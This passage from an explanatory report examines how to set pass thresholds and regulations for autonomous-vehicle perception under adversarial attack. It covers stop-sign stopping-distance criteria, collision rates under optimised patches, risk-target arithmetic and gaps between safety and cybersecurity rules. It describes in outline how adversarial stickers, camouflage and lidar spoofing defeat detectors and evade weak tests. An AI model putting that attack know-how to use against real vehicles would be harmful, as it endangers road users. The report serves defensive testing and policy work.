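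Sadeghi and colleagues found that perception errors could cause collisions even when detection scores were near-perfect. They also tried a score that is half the standard detection score and half a measure that falls as the longest unbroken stretch of missed detections of an object grows. They reason that a tracker removes flicker but cannot recover an object that stays missing. This score better matches the effect of a sticker, but it still treats a gap far from the object as equally serious as one just before braking.

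### Confidence before the stopping distance

A car needs to know about a stop sign while it can still stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a NIST study, build their criterion on that distance:

sd = s × r/3.6 + s²/(250 × f)

- sd is the stopping distance in metres.
- s is the speed in kilometres per hour.
- r is the reaction time in seconds, so the first term is the distance travelled before braking starts.
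- f is the friction between tyres and road, and the second term is the braking distance.

At 30 mph (48.3 km/h) with a reaction time of one second, the car travels 13.4 metres before it brakes. On dry asphalt, with f = 0.75, it needs another 12.4 metres, for a total of about 25.8 metres. On wet asphalt, with f = 0.25, braking takes 37.3 metres and the total is 50.7 metres.

The criterion uses five publicly available detectors. Each gives a confidence score for the stop sign, and scores below 0.20 count as zero. The mean of the five scores must reach 0.75 before the car comes within the stopping distance and stay at or above 0.75 for the rest of the approach.

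This deadline test can give the opposite verdict from the share of frames in which the sign is detected. A detector that first finds the sign at 30 metres and then never loses it meets the deadline, but detects it in only 38% of the frames within 80 metres. A detector that sees the sign everywhere except between 28 and 24 metres misses only six of 119 frames, but fails where the car must start braking.

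Vassilev and colleagues drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 30 mph in CARLA. Their first set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction (3⁵ × 4). The second set of 1,056 had more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction, including trees, graffiti and adversarial patches. They report that a significant portion of the scenarios met the criterion but don't give a pass rate, and they describe a few failures in detail. The table shows some of these failures, using the experiments' stopping distance of 25.55 metres.

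| What was wrong with the sign | Conditions | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it finally stayed above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden by a parked ambulance | Clear | about 0 | under 14 m |
| Partly hidden by a parked ambulance | Rain at night | about 0 | about 13 m |
| Partly hidden by a tree | Heavy rain, fog, low sun | 0.70 | about 8 m |
| Altered contrast, texture and colour | Clear | 0.40 | about 8 m |
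| Altered contrast, texture and colour | Clear, very low sun ahead | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered contrast, texture and colour | Fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The altered sign in clear weather is the most relevant case for an attacker. Detection confidence started at about 0.65, fell to 0.15 at 32 metres, and rose again to 0.40 at the stopping distance. It reached 0.70 at 23 metres, then dropped to 0.42 at 17 metres. The car would have had no stable detection until long after it should have started braking. The alteration is the likely cause, because confidence in an unaltered sign in good weather was well above 0.75 in time to brake.

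At the stopping distance, however, the parked ambulance did more harm than the altered sign, so a detector can fail this criterion without a cleverly designed pattern. Vassilev and colleagues also took their graffiti and patches from earlier research instead of optimising new ones against the five detectors. A pass would therefore have been weak evidence that a detector could resist an attacker.

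The fixed distance of 25.55 metres makes some of the tests too easy. It is close to the 25.8 metres that the formula gives for a dry road, but the researchers also used it for simulated downpours, in which a real car might need twice that distance to stop. The confidence figures they describe for the altered sign begin about 44 metres away, so they don't cover the full wet stopping distance.

The formula also assumes hard braking. Stopping from 30 mph in 12.4 metres takes a deceleration of about 7.2 metres per second squared, which is an emergency stop, although Vassilev and colleagues describe it as comfortable. At a gentler 3.4, the figure in one of the earlier tracker experiments, the car needs about 40 metres in total. Vassilev and colleagues cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated cars in California, with delays of up to 8 seconds when the system disengages.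 Each extra second adds 13.4 metres at 30 mph, so an attack that only slows the software down can also make the car miss its deadline.

### Why 0.75, and whose detectors?

Vassilev and colleagues say they chose 0.75 because it requires strong agreement among the detectors, which reduces false alarms, and because other researchers commonly use thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80. They also state that the value suits their scenario and is not a universal safety benchmark. The altered sign would fail at any threshold from 0.70 to 0.80. The tree in heavy rain scored 0.70 at the stopping distance, so it would have passed at that point under a slightly lower threshold, although the detection confidence later fell again.

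A detector's confidence scores can overstate its accuracy, so detections scored at 0.75 may be correct less than three-quarters of the time. Two equally reliable detectors can also give quite different scores. To choose a threshold for a real car, a manufacturer would need to measure how often detections at each score are correct, and repeat the measurement on attacked signs, because an attack can cause wrong detections with high scores.

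A more serious problem is that averaging five detectors can hide the complete failure of one. If four of them score 0.95 and an attack reduces the fifth to zero, the mean is 0.76 and the sign passes, but a car relying on the fifth detector would miss the sign. If two detectors drop to zero, the mean can't exceed 0.60, so the criterion does catch attacks that transfer widely. But an attacker targeting one car needs to fool only that car's detector, so its manufacturer should apply the threshold to that detector alone.

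All five detectors were trained on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. This makes the comparison fair and lets anyone repeat the experiment. However, the detectors may share weaknesses, and their failures are weak evidence of how detectors trained on a manufacturer's own road footage would perform. In the car-park experiment, most of the hiding attacks failed on production cars despite working well on academic detectors. The NIST figures are therefore best read as a demonstration of the method.

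Two drives with a real car show that the criterion can be too strict as well as too lenient. In both, a human drove and another person partly blocked the sign. At 10 mph, confidence passed 0.75 about 28 metres away and stayed high until it fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres. It recovered at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. This counts as a failure, but a car that kept track of earlier detections would probably have stopped. At 25 mph, none of the detectors had found the sign by the stopping distance of 19 metres, and confidence reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres, so keeping track of earlier detections could not have helped.

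The criterion has no requirement for roads without a stop sign. A detector that reported a stop sign everywhere with a confidence of 0.9 would pass every approach, so a complete test also needs a limit on false detections.

### Counting collisions under attack

A vehicle-level threshold avoids many of these difficulties because it is based on what the car does. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) tests OpenPilot's cruise control in simulation and counts an attack as successful only if the car hits the vehicle ahead. Randomly generated patches succeeded in 0.7% of cases and optimised ones in 100%, so whether the system met a 1% limit would depend on which patches the manufacturer used. The 100% is a worst case, since the researchers left the car's safety interventions off and their attack updated the patch during the drive, which a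 printed sticker can't do.

Collision rates under attack should be compared with the rates without an attack. On one recorded drive in *Off the Rails*, a printed-style patch raised the collision rate of two planners from 16.7% to 33.3%, and that of a third from 8.3% to 25.0%. The increase is 16.7 percentage points for all three, but the rate doubled for the first two and tripled for the third, so a limit on the ratio could separate planners that a limit on the difference would treat alike. All these rates are multiples of one twelfth, so they may come from as few as 12 cases, with two extra collisions per planner. That would be too few to rank the planners by either measure.

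*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) reports the performance loss in hostile traffic relative to ordinary driving, which isolates the effect of the attack. A pass threshold based on relative loss also needs an absolute limit, because a planner that collides in one out of six cases without any attack is unfit for the road, however little an attack worsens its performance.

Combined scores can hide the most important failures. The CARLA driving score that Sahu and colleagues used multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that runs a stop sign and finishes the route scores 80. A car that stops safely halfway and stays there scores 50, the same as one that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route. With a pass mark of 75, a car that ran a stop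 sign because an attack hid it would pass, while the car that stopped safely would fail.

*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports separate rates for collisions, leaving the road, departing from the route and getting stuck, which distinguishes attacks that make the car stop from those that steer it into danger. Testers could set a strict limit on collisions and a looser one on unnecessary stops, except on fast roads, where a sudden stop can cause a crash.

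The European Union has already put some vehicle-level limits into its regulation on fully automated vehicles, which dates from 2022 and which the European Commission amended in 2026. Under the 2022 text, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. It must also avoid another vehicle that cuts in, as long as the time to collision is at least

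v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, β is the maximum deceleration (usually 6 metres per second squared), ρ is the 0.1 seconds allowed for starting to brake, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds.

A small delay in detection can make a vehicle fail these limits. If an attack delays detection by half a second in that cut-in, the car starts braking 8.3 metres too late and hits the other vehicle at a closing speed of about 36 km/h. The wording also makes no exception for deceived sensors, since a pedestrian in an adversarial T-shirt is still unobstructed. But a vehicle can pass a test with ordinary pedestrians and still hit one wearing the shirt, so the limit protects against attacks only if the test includes them.

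A careful human driver is another possible benchmark. Hawkins uses one for fog and says the detector should be no worse at spotting stop signs than a competent driver, although his example gives the haze limit only for the detector. This benchmark would be strict for stickers, because people can usually read a stop sign with a few on it. A tester could show drivers the same approaches to a sign and require the car to stop wherever they would. The test would work less well for a realistic fake sign, which might fool people too. Accident statistics can't replace such a test, since they presumably include almost no crashes caused by patterns that only a machine misreads.

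### Dividing a risk target

Manufacturers can also derive a detector's pass threshold from an acceptable level of harm. The EU regulation gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on current accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. According to guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, these data don't isolate the performance of competent and careful drivers. A target based on such drivers would presumably be stricter.

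Most errors do no harm, so the permitted rate of errors is higher than the permitted rate of deaths. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the calculation from ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any component breaking:

R = A / (P_E × P_C × P_S)

- R is the permitted rate of the dangerous behaviour, such as driving past a stop sign.
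- A is the permitted rate of harm.
- P_E is the probability that the situation could cause harm, for example because another car is crossing.
- P_C is the probability that nobody can then avoid the collision.
- P_S is the probability that the collision is severe enough to count.

Suppose traffic is crossing at one in 10 missed stop signs, one in 10 of those encounters ends in a collision, and one in 100 collisions is fatal. Each missed sign then has a 10⁻⁴ chance of causing a death, so a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour allows one missed sign per 1,000 hours. If the car meets ten stop signs an hour, it can miss at most one in 10,000.

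That would use up the whole target on stop signs. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes an approval rule under which the combined failure rate of perception, planning and actuation must stay below the target. If missed stop signs get a hundredth of the total, the car may miss one sign in a million.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, connect such rates to single frames. In their example, a car with a lidar detector approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, recording ten frames per second. The tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more frames without braking can make a crash unavoidable. A crash therefore needs at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 test frames from uncrowded scenes, and the researchers raised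 this to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is

Σ C(55, k) × 0.067ᵏ × 0.933⁵⁵⁻ᵏ = 1.15 × 10⁻⁵

where the sum runs over k from 14 to 55, and C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55.

Only 67 of the test frames showed crowded scenes. The detector missed the car in 4.5% of them, slightly less often than before, but allowing for sampling error raised the miss rate to 11% and the chance of 14 misses to 2.1 × 10⁻³. Crowded scenes make up about 4% of driving but almost 90% of the calculated risk, mainly because so few frames were tested.

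The overall upper bound is one crash in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume junctions every 500 metres with a stopped car at each, which at 40 km/h means 80 approaches an hour and up to one crash every 125 hours. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and 14 scattered misses would often be harmless. Even so, the result shows that a detector that finds the car in about 95% of frames may fall far short of a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

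The independence assumption, however, is optimistic. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for unusual cars, where a detector that misses the car once will probably keep missing it. If the 6.7% miss rate came entirely from cars that the detector always misses, the chance of 14 misses would be 6.7%, about 5,800 times the figure above. Adversarial camouflage deliberately makes an ordinary car unusual. Even if misses stayed independent, a pattern that raised the miss rate to 25% would produce 14 or more misses on about half of the longest approaches.

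If a system is allowed to miss one object in a million and has two independent detectors, each can miss one in 1,000. Testing for one in 1,000 is far easier, so Betschinske and colleagues list redundancy among the ways to reduce test driving. They and the JRC both say this works only if the detectors are independent. An attack that fools both detectors at once, such as a specially shaped object, removes the benefit, so a manufacturer can't multiply the detectors' ordinary miss rates to get the system's miss rate under attack.

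### How often will anyone attack?

For ordinary hazards, Betschinske and colleagues split the rate of dangerous behaviour into two factors:

rate of dangerous behaviour = P(dangerous behaviour | trigger) × rate of triggers

For hazards such as fog or a stopped car, engineers can measure both how often perception fails when the hazard is present and how often the hazard occurs. For an adversarial sticker, attack tests can estimate the failure rate but not how often attacks occur.

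Existing methods don't estimate the number of attacks per hour. *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (Klemenc and Trittenbach, 2023) defines the probability of damage as the chance that an attack succeeds multiplied by the chance that nobody detects it. The paper rightly simulates an efficient attacker instead of random changes, but its probability applies only once an adversary is already attacking. *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) rates 35 papers on camera attacks by impact and feasibility, each from one to four, and combines the two into a risk level from one to five. These levels help to decide which attacks to address first, but they can't be converted into attacks per hour. The JRC guidance acknowledges limited experience in evaluating the risk left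 by security attacks on automated vehicles, and refers to the UN's cybersecurity rule instead.

One way around the gap is to assume the attack is present and set a threshold for how the car then behaves. Every test in this section that uses an altered sign or a patch works this way. The result can support a pass threshold, but it can't show that the total risk meets a target of 10⁻⁷.

A manufacturer can also work backwards to find the maximum acceptable rate of attacks. Suppose it reserves 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour for attacks on stop signs, a hundredth of the target, and that one missed sign in 10,000 leads to a death, as in the example above. If an attack hides the sign on half of all approaches, the car can encounter at most one attacked sign every 50,000 hours. If a defence cuts the attack's success rate to 5%, the maximum rises to one every 5,000 hours. Regulators and city authorities could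 then discuss whether attacks are likely to stay below that maximum, which is easier than predicting the actual rate.

The tolerable rate also depends on the attacker's choices. Someone who wants a crash would pick a busy junction, where traffic is nearly always crossing instead of one time in ten, and the car could then tolerate only a tenth as many attacks. Attacks may also come in bursts. Betschinske and colleagues use a statistical model in which events occur independently and at a constant average rate, but a pattern posted online could appear on hundreds of signs within a week and work on every car with the same software. A manufacturer would therefore need to watch for attacked signs after deployment and decide in advance how many would make it restrict or withdraw the service.

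## What standards and regulations require

As of December 2026, no standard or regulation for automated vehicles appears to set a pass threshold for adversarial inputs. Safety rules mostly cover unintentional errors, while cybersecurity rules mostly cover people who interfere with a vehicle's electronics. An adversarial sticker on a stop sign fits neither category well, because it is deliberate but doesn't touch the electronics. The newest rules also rely more on manufacturers' arguments that their vehicles are safe enough than on fixed tests. Whether anyone tests for stickers therefore depends largely on the manufacturer and the authority that reviews its argument.

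### Voluntary standards

Engineers can use five main documents from standards bodies. Four come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which published one of them jointly with SAE. The fifth, UL 4600, comes from the American safety organisation UL. None is legally binding in itself, but a regulator may accept compliance as evidence of good practice.

| Document | Subject | Deliberate deception of sensors | Numerical limit on risk |
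|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough | Excludes cybersecurity threats | None; the manufacturer sets its own |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI components in vehicles | No heading on attacks | None |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity of vehicle electronics | Covers attacks through a general method | None; rates risks from 1 to 5 |
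| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Design and validation of Level 3 and Level 4 systems | Discusses cybersecurity where it affects safety | None |
| UL 4600 (2020) | Safety cases for autonomous products | Asks for a security plan but leaves the methods to other standards | None |

The exclusion of deliberate patterns from ISO 21448 matters most, because engineers normally use that standard to analyze detectors that fail when nothing is broken. A stop sign with stickers on it would otherwise be a good example, since the car misses the sign even though the camera and software work as designed. The exclusion lets a manufacturer leave such patterns out of its ISO 21448 analysis and pass them to its cybersecurity team.

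A team assessing the risk of attacks on a vehicle's perception system would probably use ISO/SAE 21434. The team rates how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is, combines the two into a risk value, and decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. One way to rate feasibility is by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. A test report that records the attacker's effort supplies much of this information. The feasibility rating can change quickly, however. Experts may need months to design a pattern that hides a stop sign from a particular car, but once someone posts it online, anyone with a printer can use it.

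ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deliberately sets no numerical acceptance criterion. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on reaching an acceptable level of remaining risk to be possible. The document instead gives principles for building a separate safety argument for each project, with clauses on choosing metrics and thresholds, virtual and physical testing, and periodically re-examining the argument once vehicles are in use.

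ISO/PAS 8800 covers unsafe behaviour caused by wrong AI outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. An adversarial sticker causes a wrong output, so a manufacturer could reasonably treat it as within scope. The table of contents has a heading on preventing misuse, and ISO's August 2024 draft lists "robust learning" as a training measure, a term that might include adversarial training. ISO has already marked the document for revision, and the revised version could state whether it covers deliberately misleading inputs.

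### Sensors in the UN's cybersecurity rule

UN Regulation No. 155 is binding in the countries that apply it, and in the EU it has covered all new vehicles since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to have a certified cybersecurity management system. For each type of vehicle, they must assess the risks, protect against them, and test the protections before approval. The testing must be "appropriate and sufficient", but the regulation doesn't set a required success rate or number of trials.

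Annex 5 lists threats that the risk assessment must consider, and two of them concern sensors. Entry 16.3 is interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. Entry 32.1 includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, and gives the example of using a magnet to tamper with a sensor connected to the gearbox. Neither entry mentions printed patterns or laser spoofing.

Lidar spoofing fits entry 16.3 easily, because the attacker sends a signal into the sensor. A sticker on a sign is harder to classify. A broad reading of entry 32.1 would cover it, because the sticker changes the information that the camera collects. But that entry is about physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems, and its example, tampering with a sensor using a magnet, requires access to the car. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign never touches the vehicle, and the camera records the scene accurately.

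The rule's suggestion to correlate data from different sources is also more useful against lasers than against stickers, because a camera can show that a phantom wall isn't real, but a lidar can't read the word STOP. For stickered signs, an up-to-date map that records stop signs would be a better second source.

The experts responsible for the rule are working on amendments, but their September 2026 agenda covered other matters, including vehicles built in several stages, arrangements between approval authorities, and separate approval of components, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules. Component approval could eventually matter for sensors, since an authority could test a lidar's resistance to spoofing once and apply the result to every car that uses it. That test would cover only part of the problem, because the effect of spoofing also depends heavily on the detector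 and its training data.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, both on automated driving. Their content is similar, but they belong to different treaties and have different legal effects.

Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a wait of about a month.

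The global regulation also suits countries without such approvals, including the United States. It doesn't bind manufacturers until a country puts it into national law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, each party to the treaty should start a process to adopt all or part of the regulation. A country that decides it can't do so has to notify the UN forum in writing and explain why.

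Both rules centre on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its ODD. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary from the UN commission that hosts the forum, lists the other main parts of the global regulation. The manufacturer must have a safety management system (company-wide processes for finding and controlling risks), validate the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after deployment. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

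The rules set a qualitative benchmark. Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the global regulation has no single "bright-line" performance measure.

Neither rule's public summary mentions deception of sensors, but that doesn't settle how an authority will apply the full text. A strict authority could make a good argument from the human benchmark. A careful driver stops at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a car that drives through does worse than that driver, regardless of who put the stickers there. A lenient authority could reply that the benchmark is about overall safety, which a rare attack hardly changes.

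The rules also require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. This matters for adversarial testing because much of it takes place in simulation. Credibility has to be specific to the attack, though, because a simulator that reproduces braking and pedestrians' movements well may still misrepresent printed ink or false laser echoes, as in some of the earlier experiments.

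A guidance document may make the requirements more specific. The May 2026 version covers safety cases and simulation credibility, among other subjects, but adds no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The UN forum could adopt a revised text in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The guidance could recommend adversarial tests as evidence but not require them. The drafting group has also begun listing issues for a second phase of work on the two rules.

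### The European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets binding EU rules for fully automated vehicles that operate in a set area, run between fixed points or park themselves. It combines a review of the manufacturer's safety argument with fixed scenarios that include the pedestrian and cut-in limits described earlier.

Paragraph 7.1.1 leaves the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer, who must consider accident data, the performance of careful and competent drivers, and the state of the technology. The indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour comes from a footnote to this paragraph. The footnote also allows other measures if the manufacturer can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk. The Commission's March 2026 amendment to the regulation left both the paragraph and the footnote unchanged.

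A manufacturer may also depart from the parameters of the fixed scenarios if it documents its reasons, shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk, and supports its assumptions with data from vehicles in service. The approval authority then makes spot checks to see whether the safety argument is logical and whether the manufacturer has followed it in practice.

Several provisions touch on deliberate deception without dealing with it directly:

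- Paragraph 8.1 of Annex II requires protection from unauthorised access and refers to UN Regulation No. 155. A sticker requires no access.
- The manufacturer's hazard analysis has to cover intentional tampering with the driving system. A sign at the roadside isn't part of that system.
- The same analysis has to cover cybersecurity threats to safety, again through Regulation No. 155.
- The definition of operational safety includes hazards from missed and false detections, and from foreseeable misuse or errors by other road users.

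The last provision gives the best grounds for including adversarial inputs, because a stop sign hidden from the perception system is a missed detection, whatever the cause. But the definition's examples of disturbances are fog, rain, shadows, sunlight and infrastructure, and someone who puts a sticker on a sign does not clearly count as a road user making an error.

An approval authority could already put a patterned stop sign on a test track and see how a car responds. The regulation lets it test any of the performance requirements, which include detecting traffic signs and responding to them, and the scenarios it should check include objects that are difficult to detect. If the car drove past the sign, the manufacturer might argue that the test was outside the safety rules, but it would have to do so openly.

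The EU has moved towards stricter tests for automated valet parking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has the approval authority, rather than the manufacturer, set the pass and fail criteria. The vehicle must avoid colliding with anything on its path or moving into it. Parking suits such a demanding rule because the speed limit is 30 km/h and a stopped car usually endangers nobody.

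Article 15 of the AI Act of 2024 comes closer than any of these rules to naming the problem. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take appropriate measures against "adversarial examples", meaning inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't apply directly to vehicles under the EU's approval system, but the Act requires the Commission to take such requirements into account when it makes future rules under the vehicle-safety law. The Commission made Regulation 2022/1426 under that law, so a later amendment could require testing against adversarial inputs. Article 15 sets no numerical threshold either, so the Commission would still have to choose one or leave that to manufacturers.

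### China, the United Kingdom and the United States

China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024 and excludes automatic parking, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the new standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

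The Chinese approach combines the two methods. IGARR's *China* (2026), which describes the March text, lists both a safety case assessment and conformity tests. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative told UN delegates that the national rule builds on the draft global regulation but adds more detailed provisions. Fixed tests could easily include altered signs, although the published summaries don't mention any.

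In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is binding but leaves the details to later rules. The government must publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. These principles could require manufacturers to consider hostile behaviour, but the Act itself sets no accident rate and no test for sensor deception. The government plans to have the full regulatory system working in 2027.

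The United States does not require government approval of vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on whether the global regulation's tests were feasible, whether they conflicted with existing US standards, and how they might affect innovation. A separate July 2026 docket concerns guidance, which would not bind manufacturers as a federal standard does. A US manufacturer may therefore be held responsible for an attack mainly after it has caused harm, through a recall or a lawsuit.

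### Between safety and cybersecurity

Separating safety rules from cybersecurity rules makes sense for most hazards. Engineers can estimate how often fog occurs because nobody causes it deliberately. An intruder in the vehicle's network adapts to its defences, so engineers have to consider the intruder's access, motives and effort. An adversarial input is deliberate, like an intrusion, but it reaches the car through the camera lens, as fog does.

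The table gives a plausible reading of how the rules apply to five events. An authority could interpret some of them differently.

| Event | Safety rules | Cybersecurity rules |
|---|---|---|
| A passing lorry covers a stop sign in mud | Covered as an ordinary obstruction | Not covered |
| A vandal paints over part of the sign | Probably covered as foreseeable damage | Probably not covered |
| Someone attaches a computed sticker | Unclear, because the missed sign is a safety hazard but the cause is an attack | Unclear, because nobody interferes with the vehicle |
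| Someone shines a laser into the lidar | Probably excluded as an attack | Probably covered as interference with a sensor |
| Someone changes the detector's software | Excluded | Clearly covered |

Vandals who paint graffiti and attackers who apply adversarial stickers do almost the same thing, and the car may fail in the same way. The safety rules would probably cover graffiti because it is common enough to foresee. If they exclude the stickers because a computer was used to choose the colours, manufacturers have to prepare for graffiti but not for the more effective attack.

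One response is to treat every computed pattern as a cybersecurity matter. Security engineers are used to adaptive opponents and already rate how much effort an attack needs. But their usual remedies, such as encryption, passwords and signed software, don't help against a sticker, because the camera is supposed to receive its image. The remedies that might help, such as retraining the detector, using the map or driving more cautiously, are the job of the engineers who design perception and planning.

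Another response is to treat the pattern as a safety hazard, regardless of motive. This gives the problem to the engineers who can fix it, and it fits the EU's definition, which mentions missed detections. But safety analysis normally starts with how often a hazard occurs, and an engineer can make the calculated risk negligible by entering a rate close to zero because there are no recorded attacks.

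Cross-references between the rules can leave an unintended gap. The EU's safety regulation refers cybersecurity threats to UN Regulation No. 155, which requires protection in proportion to the assessed risk but doesn't list patterns in the scene as a threat. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy both rules without testing a patterned sign if its safety and cybersecurity teams each assumed the other was responsible.

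The EU regulation requires effective communication between the departments responsible for safety and cybersecurity, which helps but doesn't settle who runs the test. A simple remedy would be to make one named team responsible for every input that can reach a sensor from outside, whatever its cause. Security engineers could supply the attacks, and safety engineers could measure what the vehicle does. The results would then belong in the safety case, along with an explicit assumption about how often attacks happen.

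### Fixed tests or safety cases?

If a regulator required every car to approach 50 patterned stop signs and stop at each one, anyone with the signs and a track could repeat the test. Buyers and insurers could compare cars, and a manufacturer would struggle to explain away a failure. A safety case, by contrast, may run to thousands of pages, and two competent reviewers could disagree about it.

Fixed tests also reduce a conflict of interest. Under a safety-case rule, the manufacturer chooses which hazards to consider, proposes the criteria and runs most of the tests, and it loses money if the car is judged not ready. Independent review helps, but the reviewers start with much less information. In the EU, the most sensitive analysis stays on the manufacturer's premises, where officials can inspect it. An authority with few machine-learning specialists might not notice that an attack search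 was too weak to find anything.

The main argument against testing with fixed attacks is that systems can learn to pass the test. The patch-smoothing defence LGS and the Go program KataGo both withstood known attacks but not new ones adapted to beat them. If a regulator published its 50 test patterns, manufacturers would include them in their training data. A pass would then show that the car recognises those 50 signs, but give little evidence about how it would handle a new one.

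Regulations also change slowly. Sidley puts the work on the global regulation at roughly ten years. A list of attacks fixed at the start of that work would have left out the black and white stickers that Eykholt and colleagues published in 2017, and all the lidar attacks at driving speed. Different cars also need different tests, since a lidar test doesn't apply to a camera-only car and a slow shuttle has more time to recover from a missed detection.

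In a safety case, the manufacturer can describe the car's sensors and ODD, report attacks designed for that car, and update the argument when researchers publish a better method. It can also state how many attacks per hour the argument assumes and what will happen if monitoring reveals more. The pass threshold of a fixed test also depends on an assumed attack rate, but the test has no provision for stating it.

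This flexibility is useful only if someone insists that the safety case cover adversarial inputs. Otherwise, a safety case can omit them, and a reviewer who isn't looking for them may approve it. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, welcomes the new UN rules but describes them as the start of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. That description is sensible, at least for adversarial inputs, because the rules allow for evidence without specifying what it should be.

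A regulator could combine the advantages of both approaches by standardizing the test procedure instead of the patterns. The rule would specify what the attackers know, how much searching they must do, how many road scenes they use, and how the car must behave. An independent team would compute new patterns for each car, print the best ones and test them on a track beside ordinary signs. The manufacturer couldn't train on the patterns in advance, and the results would still be comparable because the team would put the same effort into attacking every car.

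The computing should be manageable. The search of 300 road scenes described earlier would take 6 million steps, or about a week on one graphics card at ten steps per second. The track work would cost more, but the team would need to print only a small selection of the patterns.

The result would depend on the attackers' skill, which is the harder problem. A weak team would pass a vulnerable car, and a manufacturer could look for the laboratory with the weakest team. Regulators could reduce this problem by planting known weaknesses in copies of a detector and approving only laboratories that find most of them. They would also have to increase the required effort as attacks improve, which is easier if the required amount is in guidance they can revise than if it is in a UN regulation that took about a decade to finalise.
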